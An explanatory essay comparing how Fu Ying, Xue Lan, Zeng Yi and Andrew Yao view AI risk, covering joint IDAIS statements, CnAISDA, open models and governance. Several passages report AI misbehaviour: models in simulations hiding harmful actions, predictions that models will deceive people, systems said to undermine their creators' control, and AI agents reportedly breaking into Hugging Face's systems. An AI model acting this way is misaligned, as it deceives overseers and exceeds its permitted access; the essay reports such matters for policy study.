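# Fu Ying's views on AI compared with those of Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao

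## The four people and the record of their views

Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao are prominent Chinese participants in the international debate about the dangers of advanced AI. Fu is a retired diplomat, Xue a scholar of science policy, Zeng an AI researcher and Yao a theoretical computer scientist. All four have signed statements with Western scientists calling for limits on AI. Each has also had some part in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. Comparing Fu's positions with theirs helps to separate what she argues as a former diplomat from what Chinese specialists who worry about AI tend to argue anyway. However, the four know each other's work and share committees, so their agreement counts for less than agreement among strangers would.

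### Terms

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or more. Existential risk is the extreme case, human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. Possible causes include misuse by malicious people and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Many of the warnings concern systems more capable than today's: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most mental tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

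Red lines are things that AI systems must never do and that developers must never build them to do, such as copying themselves without permission. An open-source model, in the loose sense common in this field, is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Track-two dialogues are unofficial talks between experts and former officials from different countries.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) complicates the record of their views because it means both "safety" and "security", as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out. It also forms part of the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. A Chinese speaker who calls for AI *anquan* may therefore be thinking of a runaway system, a data leak or a threat to the state, and only the context shows which.

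### Careers and posts

Fu Ying served as China's ambassador to the United Kingdom, Australia and the Philippines, as vice minister of foreign affairs, and later as chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. She is the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. She came to AI through foreign policy. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, she recalls a panel on AI in Beijing in November 2019 with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. A month earlier, CISS had begun a joint project on AI-enabled weapons with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, she also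 led the drafting of a set of AI principles that year, one of which was that AI should be safe and controllable. Their paper is the fullest outside account of CnAISDA and the people around it.

Xue Lan studies how governments manage science and technology. At Tsinghua, he is dean of the Institute for AI International Governance and of Schwarzman College, where about 80 percent of the master's students come from outside China. He also advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, which include keeping AI under human control at all times. In 2024 he led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that described AI safety as a "global public good". Two months later he signed an international statement with the same phrase in its heading.

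Zeng Yi, often written Yi Zeng, is the only one of the four who does not work at Tsinghua. He is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and works on brain-inspired AI, ethics and safety. He is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a municipal body that appears to run safety tests on Chinese models. His international posts outnumber those of the other three. SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025) lists expert roles with the United Nations advisory body on AI, UNESCO on AI ethics and the World Health Organization on AI in healthcare. He has also briefed the UN Security Council.

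Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of its College of AI, and he heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. His elite undergraduate programme, the Yao Class, has supplied founders and researchers to several leading Chinese AI start-ups. Xi Jinping has praised his scientific work in a public letter. Researchers at his institutes also produce evidence on AI risk. *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, describes one such paper from March 2025. The researchers tested 12 language models in 14,400 simulated crisis decisions and found that many chose harmful actions and then tried to hide them.

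Yao is an academic member of Xue's governance institute at Tsinghua, and he and Xue, with others, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks. Zeng sits on the national committee that Xue chaired when it issued the 2021 norms. Zeng also co-chairs the AI committee of the World Internet Conference (2026), and Xue is one of its advisers. Fu is somewhat less connected to the other three. Her own centre deals with international security, and her ties to them are mainly through the two bodies described next.

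### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of Chinese and Western scientists and some governance experts. Each meeting ends with a signed statement. Yao convened the first at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, supports the series. Meetings followed in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024), Shanghai (July 2025) and London (April 2026).

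The participants usually hold a few days of closed discussion and agree on a text. In Beijing and Shanghai they then took the text to senior Chinese officials and company executives, and in Venice to a group of policymakers, so the statements serve partly as lobbying documents.

Yao and Zeng signed the first three statements. Fu and Xue signed the Beijing and Venice statements. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference names Yao, Xue and Fu among the Shanghai signers. It does not mention Zeng, but it lists only some of the signers. Yao also signed in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

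### CnAISDA

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that would test advanced models and study their risks. Other governments followed. China had signed the summit's declaration but had no such institute.

Singer and colleagues trace the Chinese response through 2024. At a Beijing conference in June, several Chinese panellists spoke warmly of founding an AI safety institute. In July the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years, adopted the goal of an AI safety "supervision and regulation system". Several groups then seemed to bid to become the institute, and the Shanghai and Beijing city governments set up their own bodies. In November the new international network of safety institutes met in San Francisco with ten members,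 without China. DigiChina recorded competing explanations for China's absence (bureaucratic friction in Beijing, exclusion by the organisers, Chinese fear of a public snub) but could not choose among them.

In June 2024 Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In September he spoke at the United Nations and showed a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of a safety institute. This name is an exact translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later used. Either Zeng already knew of the plan for CnAISDA or its founders adopted a name already in circulation, but the public record does not show which.

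CnAISDA debuted in Paris on 11 February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit. Xue chaired the session and told the audience that the new body would represent China in dealings with safety institutes elsewhere. Yao gave a speech. Tsinghua University's report on the event, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), lists neither Fu nor Zeng among the distinguished guests. Fu presented CnAISDA at a different event in Paris and in an opinion article in the *South China Morning Post*.

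The July 2026 version of MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, dated CnAISDA's founding to June 2025. This is wrong, because DigiChina had described CnAISDA's website on 6 February 2025 and the Paris launch came five days later. The memo cites a paper that Singer and colleagues published in June 2025, which probably explains the error. MIRI changed the date to February 2025 in its October 2026 update.

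Eight institutions make up the membership:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development

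The government chose a coalition, which avoided picking a winner among the rivals of 2024. The coalition includes the employers of Yao, Xue and Zeng, but not Zeng's own Beijing-AISI.

It is harder to say who leads CnAISDA, because it announced no director. At the launch, its website showed ten "experts" without stating their roles. MIRI names Xue, Zeng and Yao as its leadership, citing a paper by Singer and colleagues. In that paper, Singer and colleagues are more cautious about Zeng. They profile him among the people who helped to build CnAISDA, but name Fu, Yao and Xue as the figures it elevates. In a later article for the web magazine AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, they included Zeng among the "other leaders" shown on the website. The safest reading is that Zeng is one of the listed experts, that Xue and Yao do more of the visible work, and that "leadership" is a description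 by outsiders rather than an office. Singer and colleagues did not find Fu on the website, yet they call her CnAISDA's main public spokesperson.

CnAISDA has little power. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Its website existed only in English, and it used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Some member institutions test models, but CnAISDA itself does not, and its main function is to represent China abroad. Its name reflects its foreign and domestic audiences, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The Chinese word for the body means "network". Fu used that word in her newspaper article but wrote "Association" in her later essay on major-power responsibility.

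Fu said that CnAISDA had government support, and Tsinghua University wrote the same in its report of the Paris launch. No official confirmed this in public until July 2025, when Huo Fupeng did so at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Huo directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. CnAISDA ran a full session on safety at the same conference. Its formal relationship with the government remains undefined.

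China has since launched a world AI organisation that is larger than CnAISDA. It began in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). While China was still proposing it, the newsletter Geopolitechs predicted in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* that it would displace CnAISDA as the country's main body for AI safety governance. CnAISDA still operates, and two days after the launch it held a closed workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, with Yao and Xue as speakers and Fu's centre, CISS, among the co-hosts.

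### Kinds of record

The evidence for what the four think comes in several forms, and they do not deserve equal trust on every question.

A joint statement shows the minimum that each signer accepts. Yao's private fears may go well beyond the texts he has signed, and Fu may have asked for a sentence to be removed, but neither can easily disown the final text. A missing signature is weak evidence of a person's views, because the meetings are by invitation and people miss them for ordinary reasons.

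Much of Fu's essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* retells a book on AI by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, and many of its gravest warnings are theirs. She evidently thinks these warnings worth repeating at length, but quoting them as her own position goes too far. Her own views are clearest where she faults the book for its Western outlook, criticises American policy and lists China's governance initiatives.

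At the end of April 2026, Xue and Zeng took questions on Capitol Hill at a panel convened by Senator Bernie Sanders (Tsinghua University, 2026). They could not polish their answers afterwards. But the panel is better evidence of how they explain their worries than of how they defend them against objections, because the event's title presupposed existential risk and the American side included Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned on the issue for years.

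For closed meetings, the organiser's summary is often the only record. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that Yao told the July workshop about three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". The summary is useful evidence of which topics he raised but weak evidence of how likely he thinks any of the dangers is, because a staff member condensed the speech and others reviewed the text.

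In July 2026 Xue gave an interview to *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated. He praised Xi's foresight and the party's capacity to learn, often in answer to questions that invited it. He also called loss of control the most concerning category of AI risk, and said that people must prevent a cycle in which AI improves itself without human engineers. The interview shows that a prominent adviser can voice that fear in state media, but readers cannot know what the editors cut or what Xue chose to leave out. He said only that there was little reason to expect more from the United States at present, and declined to go further.

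## Catastrophic risk: joint statements and individual views

All four have signed joint warnings of catastrophe, but their individual remarks differ. Zeng and Yao state their own views of the danger in strong terms. Xue does so more briefly, and Fu mostly reports what other people think. The joint statements are therefore the main evidence that Fu takes the extreme cases seriously.

### The five IDAIS statements

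Yao and Zeng signed the first statement, which followed the Oxford meeting of October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley published the full text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories thought that malicious people could already get round the safety filters on advanced models, and might soon use those models to help develop weapons of mass destruction. They also thought that later systems might escape human control, and that even AI that did what its designers intended could destabilise existing institutions. Given all these dangers, they wrote that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades. The Chinese version uses "will" (将) instead, so whoever prepared it did not tone the warning down for readers in China.

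They wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives, and to monitor large data centres. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down every copy of it. They also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Fu and Xue are not on the list of signatories, which consists mostly of scientists.

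All four signed the next statement, in Beijing in March 2024. The Oxford group had called for red lines without naming any. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
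- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines

Enforcing the other four rules depends on the rule against deception. For example, regulators can enforce a ban on self-copying only if their tests show whether a model is able and inclined to copy itself, and the tests are worthless if the model hides this.

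The Beijing signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and cited Cold War cooperation to avert nuclear war as a precedent. Under their strict enforcement proposals, developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, for example by rigorous testing or mathematical proof. A country's access to global markets would depend on an international audit of whether its regulations met common standards. By signing, Fu, a former vice foreign minister, endorsed a scheme under which outside auditors could affect where Chinese companies sold their AI.

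In Venice in September 2024, all four again signed a joint statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. It does not use the word "existential", but it is more urgent about timing, warning that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time" and that the science needed to control advanced AI systems does not yet exist. The signatories asked governments to set up an international body to coordinate national safety authorities and prepare for emergencies. Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve this analysis before any further training or release.

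The Venice group also wanted research into verification, or ways for governments to check what developers and other governments claim about their AI. Possible methods ranged from outside audits to mechanisms built into AI chips. In the longer term, the group wanted states to create an international regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks. Until then, states should cooperate on safety and keep that cooperation separate from their competition over AI capabilities. Fu has made much the same appeal for separation when speaking alone, but the verification measures go well beyond it.

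Concordia AI notes that earlier IDAIS texts had placed the risks largely in the future, while the text from the July 2025 Shanghai meeting describes some current systems as already having "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Fu, Xue and Yao were among the signatories, who called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that other countries could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

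Zeng is not on the full Shanghai list, but he endorsed AI Red Lines, a separate international call for the same kind of limits.

The London statement of April 2026 is narrower. It concerns attacks by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, and mentions loss of control only as one of the dangers that might follow. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in English and Chinese. The statement predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The English version called some damage "now likely", while the Chinese version described it as already hard to avoid. The statement predicted that biological misuse would come more slowly, but said advanced models already outperformed PhD-level experts on tasks relevant to designing pathogens.

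The London proposals are also more practical than the earlier ones. Governments and developers would set out in a legal compact the levels of cyber capability that trigger testing and a delay before release. Developers would check the identity of people using the most dangerous capabilities. Companies that synthesise DNA would have to screen their orders. The signatories gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination.

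Yao signed in London. Neither Tsinghua University's report nor Tsinghua AIR's mentions Fu, Xue or Zeng, so it is unclear whether they also signed.

### Other public letters

According to MIRI, Zeng signed two open letters on AI in 2023, before IDAIS began. The first, in March, called on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The second, in May, was a single sentence saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

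Yao also signed a statement, made public in October 2025, from the Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit behind the pause letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported development. This goes further than the Beijing red lines, which forbid certain kinds of behaviour but would in principle allow a superintelligent system that avoided all of them.

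The table shows which of these texts each of the four signed. "Unclear" means that there is no reliable evidence either way.

| Statement | Fu | Xue | Zeng | Yao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | Signed | Unclear |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | Signed | Unclear |
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Not listed | Not listed | Signed | Signed |
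| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Signed | Signed | Not listed | Signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Signed |
| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Signed |

### Zeng and Yao on superintelligence

Of the four, Zeng has the most developed argument for why superintelligence would be dangerous. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. In the long term, he worried that nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, and that finding one might take decades. In a March 2024 interview, he compared the gap in intelligence between a superintelligence and people to the one between people and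 ants.

The argument does not require a hostile machine, since people seldom hate ants but build over anthills when it suits them. Unlike ants, which did not design people, engineers do shape the goals of an AI system. But Zeng in effect replies that they do not yet know how to do this well enough for a system far more intelligent than they are. If learning how takes decades and superintelligence arrives sooner, somebody will have built it without that safeguard. At the Capitol Hill panel in April 2026, he still said there was neither scientific evidence nor a practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough.

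He concludes that developers should slow down. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carries his February interview with a *People's Daily* commentator under the headline "Better slow than sorry". Editors write headlines, but this one is consistent with his signing of the pause letter three years earlier. The interview began with the call to prohibit superintelligence, so the Communist Party's own newspaper was willing to discuss the idea with a scientist who favours caution.

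Yao's main worry is deception. In June 2025 he warned that large models "will deceive people" once they become sufficiently intelligent, and he called for attention to "existential risks". He made this prediction without the "may" and "could" of the joint statements. A month later he signed the Shanghai text, whose signatories said that some systems were already behaving this way. The crisis simulations at his own institutes, where models tried to hide harmful actions, are consistent with this worry, but they do not show how often models would do so in ordinary use.

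If Yao is right, several IDAIS proposals become harder to carry out, because registration, thresholds and testing before release all depend on regulators being able to find out what a model can do and tends to do. The Venice signatories partly recognised this difficulty when they wrote that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model and cannot guarantee safety. For that reason, they also asked for safety cases and monitoring after release.

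### Xue on loss of control and a pause

In the July 2026 interview that Pekingnology translated, Xue named three categories of risk: malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic risk, by which he meant AI's effects on different parts of society. He ranked loss of control first. He said that misuse and loss of control had "already begun to emerge", while systemic risk was only starting to appear because society had not yet adopted AI on a very large scale.

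He expects these problems to arrive too quickly for governments to learn by experience. He said earlier technologies gave societies decades or even a century to adapt, but a new one can now arrive like a tsunami. He accepted the common description of AI as humanity's partner, but said people must keep ultimate control and never leave value judgements to AI.

Xue gave a reason for a pause but did not endorse one. He raised the subject himself, saying that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time for a pause. When the interviewer asked whether one could work, he did not say yes or no. He said that once AI could improve itself without human engineers, nobody could know how capable it might become, and he agreed that this stage "must be avoided". This worry is close to the Beijing red line on self-improvement, which he had signed two years earlier.

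MIRI goes a little too far when it groups Xue with Zeng and Yao as people who have voiced concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI. Its memo quotes Xue only on fragmented international agreements. His interview is better evidence of serious concern, but in it he talked about loss of control and unknown capabilities and did not mention extinction.

Xue's position was also politically safe. Earlier that month, Xi Jinping had told the World AI Conference that governments must keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". In September, the national committee that sets China's AI standards wrote that AI had shown a self-accelerating trend of improving itself. That same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI urged AI companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems, and Amodei argued that a Chinese lead would endanger American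 security. The Chinese foreign ministry was less receptive to these calls. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), a ministry spokesperson responded by criticising fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition". He did not reject a slowdown itself, and may have been objecting mainly to Amodei's remark about China.

No statement by Fu for or against a pause has come to light.

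### Fu's three levels of concern

At a panel in Paris in February 2025, Fu said that most people in China see AI safety on two levels, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The first is the use of AI in fields such as finance, healthcare and city management, where the risks are already present and call for regulation and technical fixes. The second is the development of the technology itself. Fu added a third level, geopolitical interference, by which she chiefly meant American efforts to block China's technological progress and the damage they do to scientific cooperation.

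Xue's three categories and Fu's three levels overlap only in part. Xue gives loss of control its own category and ranks it most important. In Fu's scheme it falls under the development of the technology, and she said little about it there. Most of her remarks on that level listed diplomatic acts: China's Global AI Governance Initiative, its signing of the Bletchley Declaration, and a UN resolution on building AI capacity that more than 140 countries supported. On the danger itself, she said that China pays close attention to international discussions of "AGI risks" and that its scientists broadly agree with their foreign colleagues. Xue gave international rivalry no category of its own.

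*Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), a newspaper article based on the same remarks, refers instead to "the risks of generative AI". Generative AI produces content such as text and images and was already in everyday use, while AGI is the more powerful technology that the IDAIS signatories fear. Someone who read only the newspaper article would conclude that Fu was worried about fake videos and false information.

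The change is probably an editing slip, perhaps by an editor who wrongly expanded an unfamiliar abbreviation. The Chinese version, Tsinghua CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), uses "AGI" and spells it out as "general artificial intelligence". The website China-US Focus also kept "AGI risks". Fu is unlikely to have been hiding a concern about AGI from foreign readers, since it remains in two English versions.

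Even with "AGI" restored, the statements Fu signed go further than what she says in her own words. She signed the claim that AI may pose existential risks within the lifetimes of people now living, as well as demands for international audits and for checks on other states' claims about their AI. In Paris she reported that China takes an interest in the discussion of existential risk, and on oversight she mentioned only that China favours testing and evaluating systems by level of risk. The setting explains some of this gap, since a panellist answering questions has no reason to recite policy demands. But the pattern continues in her later essay on major-power responsibility, where the gravest warnings come from Kissinger and his co-authors.

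Diplomatic caution is one possible explanation. Foreign listeners may take a former vice minister's words for official policy, and questioners in Paris invited her to speak for China. She described what "China", "most people" and the scientific community thought, which left her own opinion unclear. Signing a text alongside Nobel and Turing Award winners left her less exposed than making the same claim alone would have.

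But official Chinese language was less restrained than this explanation implies. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that humanity must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu's centre, wrote about "the existential risks of AI" two months after the Paris panel, and Fu signed the Shanghai statement that July. So she could evidently have said more in Paris without breaking with Beijing or her colleagues.

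The other explanation is that she ranks the dangers differently. In Paris she recalled what she told Kissinger in 2019 when he raised his fears about AI. If the United States and China worked together with the rest of humanity, she said, people would find a way to keep AI under control. If countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, the machines were "more likely to gain the upper hand". Here Fu does speak of loss of control in her own voice, and she makes it depend on relations between states. On this reading, geopolitical interference largely determines whether people can manage the technical risks.

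This is also where she differs most from Zeng. He says that even full cooperation between the two governments would leave the scientific problem unsolved, because nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence protect people. Fu's reply to Kissinger was more hopeful, although the versions vary in confidence: "we'll find a way" in the English text from CISS, "we should be able to" in the newspaper, and something like "it should be possible" in Chinese. The Venice statement, which both signed, is closer to Zeng's view, since its signatories said plainly that the science of control did not yet exist.

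A difference in how Fu ranks the risks explains more of the record than caution does, because it accounts for both what she added and what she left out. Caution may still explain why she attributes concern about AGI to others. The evidence for both explanations is thin, since her fullest remarks on the subject come from a single week in February 2025.

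## Open models and the role of government: panels, testimony and interviews

Fu also made her fullest argument for open-source models that week in Paris, at a forum the Tony Blair Institute held on 10 February 2025 alongside the AI Action Summit. She shared the stage with Yoshua Bengio, who had just led the *International AI Safety Report*, and Alondra Nelson, who had advised the Biden administration on AI policy. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a cheap and powerful open-source model a few weeks earlier, so in defending open models Fu was also defending China's newest success.

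### The Paris panel

The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that Fu began by jokingly thanking Bengio for his "very, very long" report. She said that the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages and admitted that she had not finished it. She also poked fun at the name "AI safety institute", saying that China had called its own body a network because the world already had plenty of institutes and "network" stressed collaboration.

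Fu Ying argued that people find and fix flaws in open models sooner because they can see how the models work. She also said that openness suits the Chinese belief that AI should benefit people, and that the secrecy of some large companies is more worrying than openness. Bengio objected that criminals could misuse open models, but he granted that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

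The published accounts differ in tone and, more importantly, in how strong a claim they attribute to Fu. The BBC described "heated exchanges", while Tsinghua CISS, her own centre, described a "lively discussion" and left out the joke. The BBC also wrote that Fu considered open source the most effective way to keep AI from causing harm, but this is a reporter's paraphrase. Its direct quotation, that openness gives "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", supports a more modest claim, as does Zhao's *South China Morning Post* report, *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*. The fairest version to hold her to is in her own newspaper article, where she wrote that open source "carries risks but in practice enables a more timely discovery" of vulnerabilities.

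Her centre also left out her remark, reported by the BBC, that the Chinese move faster than the West "but it's full of problems". China's state broadcaster, CGTN, left out more. Its article *Fu Ying says international cooperation only viable way to keep AI power* (2025), which uses copy from the Xinhua news agency, gives her case for open source without mentioning that open models carry risks or that Bengio disagreed.

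### Finding flaws and recalling copies

Fu's first point comes from ordinary software, where it has held up well. Anyone can read an open-source program, find an error and publish a fix that protects users who install it. An AI model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program, so outsiders learn about the model mainly by running it and studying what happens inside. They do find flaws this way, and they don't need any company's permission.

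Repair is harder because nobody can recall parameters after publication, as Cheung and Wang (2026) point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. The argument therefore works better for accidents than for misuse. A hospital whose model has a security hole wants the repaired version, but a criminal using a model to help write malicious software will keep the old one. Bengio's objection was about such misuse, and in her article Fu answers it only by noting what he had conceded.

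Both sides have gained new evidence since the panel. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (The Next Web) reports that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, replied that a gang of extortionists can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites an American and British government analysis which found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, although the analysts rated the best Chinese models well behind the best American ones at carrying out such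 attacks.

Fu's complaint about secrecy is fair, because outsiders can check a closed model only as far as its owner allows. But the owner can also withdraw the model or cut off an abusive user, and inspectors could examine it without everyone receiving a copy. Five months earlier, in Venice, Fu had signed a statement that would let governments require independent experts to review a developer's safety analysis. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes that developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. None of the accounts of the Paris panel mentions Fu discussing such options.

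In her essay on major-power responsibility, Fu also argued that open models help to restrain monopolies. The problem of recall does not weaken this argument, which concerns who controls AI, because no company or government can take away a model that nobody can recall.

Her centre has since studied the danger that Bengio raised. Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, examined how terrorists and criminal groups might misuse AI, after talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. Speakers on a later Tsinghua CISS podcast discussed the governance problems that stronger open models create. Neither is Fu's own work, so neither shows that she has changed her mind.

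### Xue, Zeng and Yao on open models

The other three have said far less. Xue did not discuss open models in his published answers to Senator Sanders or in his *People's Daily* interview, both from 2026. His clearest statement comes from a March 2024 panel in Beijing, translated for the newsletter ChinaTalk in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024). Xue said that "open source should be encouraged" and suggested that companies share basic research and compete through closed products. He argued that people who intend harm will find a way whether models are open or closed, so governments should concentrate on preventing the abuse of any technology.

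That reply is weaker than it sounds. Even if a determined attacker can always find another way to do harm, an open model may reduce the time, money and skill required. Xue compared AI with biotechnology, but laboratories restrict access to dangerous pathogens because access matters. His division between open research and closed products also fits the industry less well than it did in 2024. In July 2026, for example, Moonshot published the parameters of its latest product, Kimi K3.

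Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Open-Source AI* (2025) is less closely connected to Xue. It welcomes an "open-source era" but warns against taking its benefits for granted, and ends by calling for "responsible" open-source AI. The same university published the 2024 paper on AI safety as a global public good, whose drafting Xue led, but that is not enough to treat the 2025 report as his view.

Neither Zeng nor Yao is known to have made an individual statement on open models. Both signed the Oxford statement, which recommends that governments register powerful open-source copies and derivatives. But someone could support registration and favour either more or fewer open releases.

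### What each wants from government

Fu mostly describes what the Chinese state already does. In Paris she presented a system in which ministries, research institutions and companies share the work on safety. She said the government draws on its experience of regulating the internet and balances innovation against risk. Her essay lists rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content, and a plan for more than 50 standards by 2026. She wrote that the rules are meant to prevent systematic abuse in the nuclear, biological, chemical and missile fields. Internationally, she favours rules that states make together. She cites a Chinese-led UN resolution and Xi's Global Governance Initiative, whose principles include sovereign equality and multilateralism. She says little about where China's system falls short or what it should do next.

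Xue offers a theory of how to regulate a technology that the government does not yet fully understand. He calls it agile governance. He explained it on Capitol Hill in April 2026, in answers that appear in Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026):

1. The government acts quickly, accepts that its rules will have holes, and updates them later.
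2. The government and companies stop playing "cat and mouse" and work on the risks together.
3. The government avoids heavy punishment where a nudge may work, unless there is a clear danger to the public interest.

The first step follows from Xue's premise that regulation is always slower than technology. If a government waits until its rules are accurate and complete, the technology will already have changed.

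He then described how China had built its system piece by piece, an approach he called adaptive governance. China began with principles, then passed general laws on personal information, data and cybersecurity. Specific regulations came later, as new kinds of AI appeared. His example was the interim measures on generative AI, China's response to large language models. Companies also made voluntary commitments.

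Xue classed these measures as adaptive governance, but their history also illustrates the agile approach. Singer and colleagues note that the government first published a restrictive draft. The final version came out in July 2023, within eight months of ChatGPT's release. It was looser and gave equal weight to development and security. The rules show that China can regulate quickly. However, their safety assessments deal mainly with politically sensitive content, so they don't show that agile governance can handle a catastrophic risk.

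Catastrophic risks are a problem for the theory because its first step assumes that the government can correct its mistakes. That may be impossible after a developer publishes a dangerous open model or people lose control of an AI system. Xue's exception for clear dangers might cover such cases, but he did not say who would decide that a danger was clear, or how early. In the July interview that Pekingnology translated, he stressed preparation but also said that lawmaking must be "rigorous, cautious, and deliberate". This is hard to reconcile with acting quickly and tolerating holes, unless he wants ministries to issue fast provisional rules while the legislature takes its time.

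Xue is more willing than Fu to question what the state can do. At the 2024 panel, an audience member asked whether China could pool its computing power centrally to make breakthroughs in AI. Xue answered that this might have been possible under the planned economy but would be very difficult today. Bit Wise noted that a government agency was working on a national computing network at the time. Xue also said on Capitol Hill that China's regulatory system still had weaknesses.

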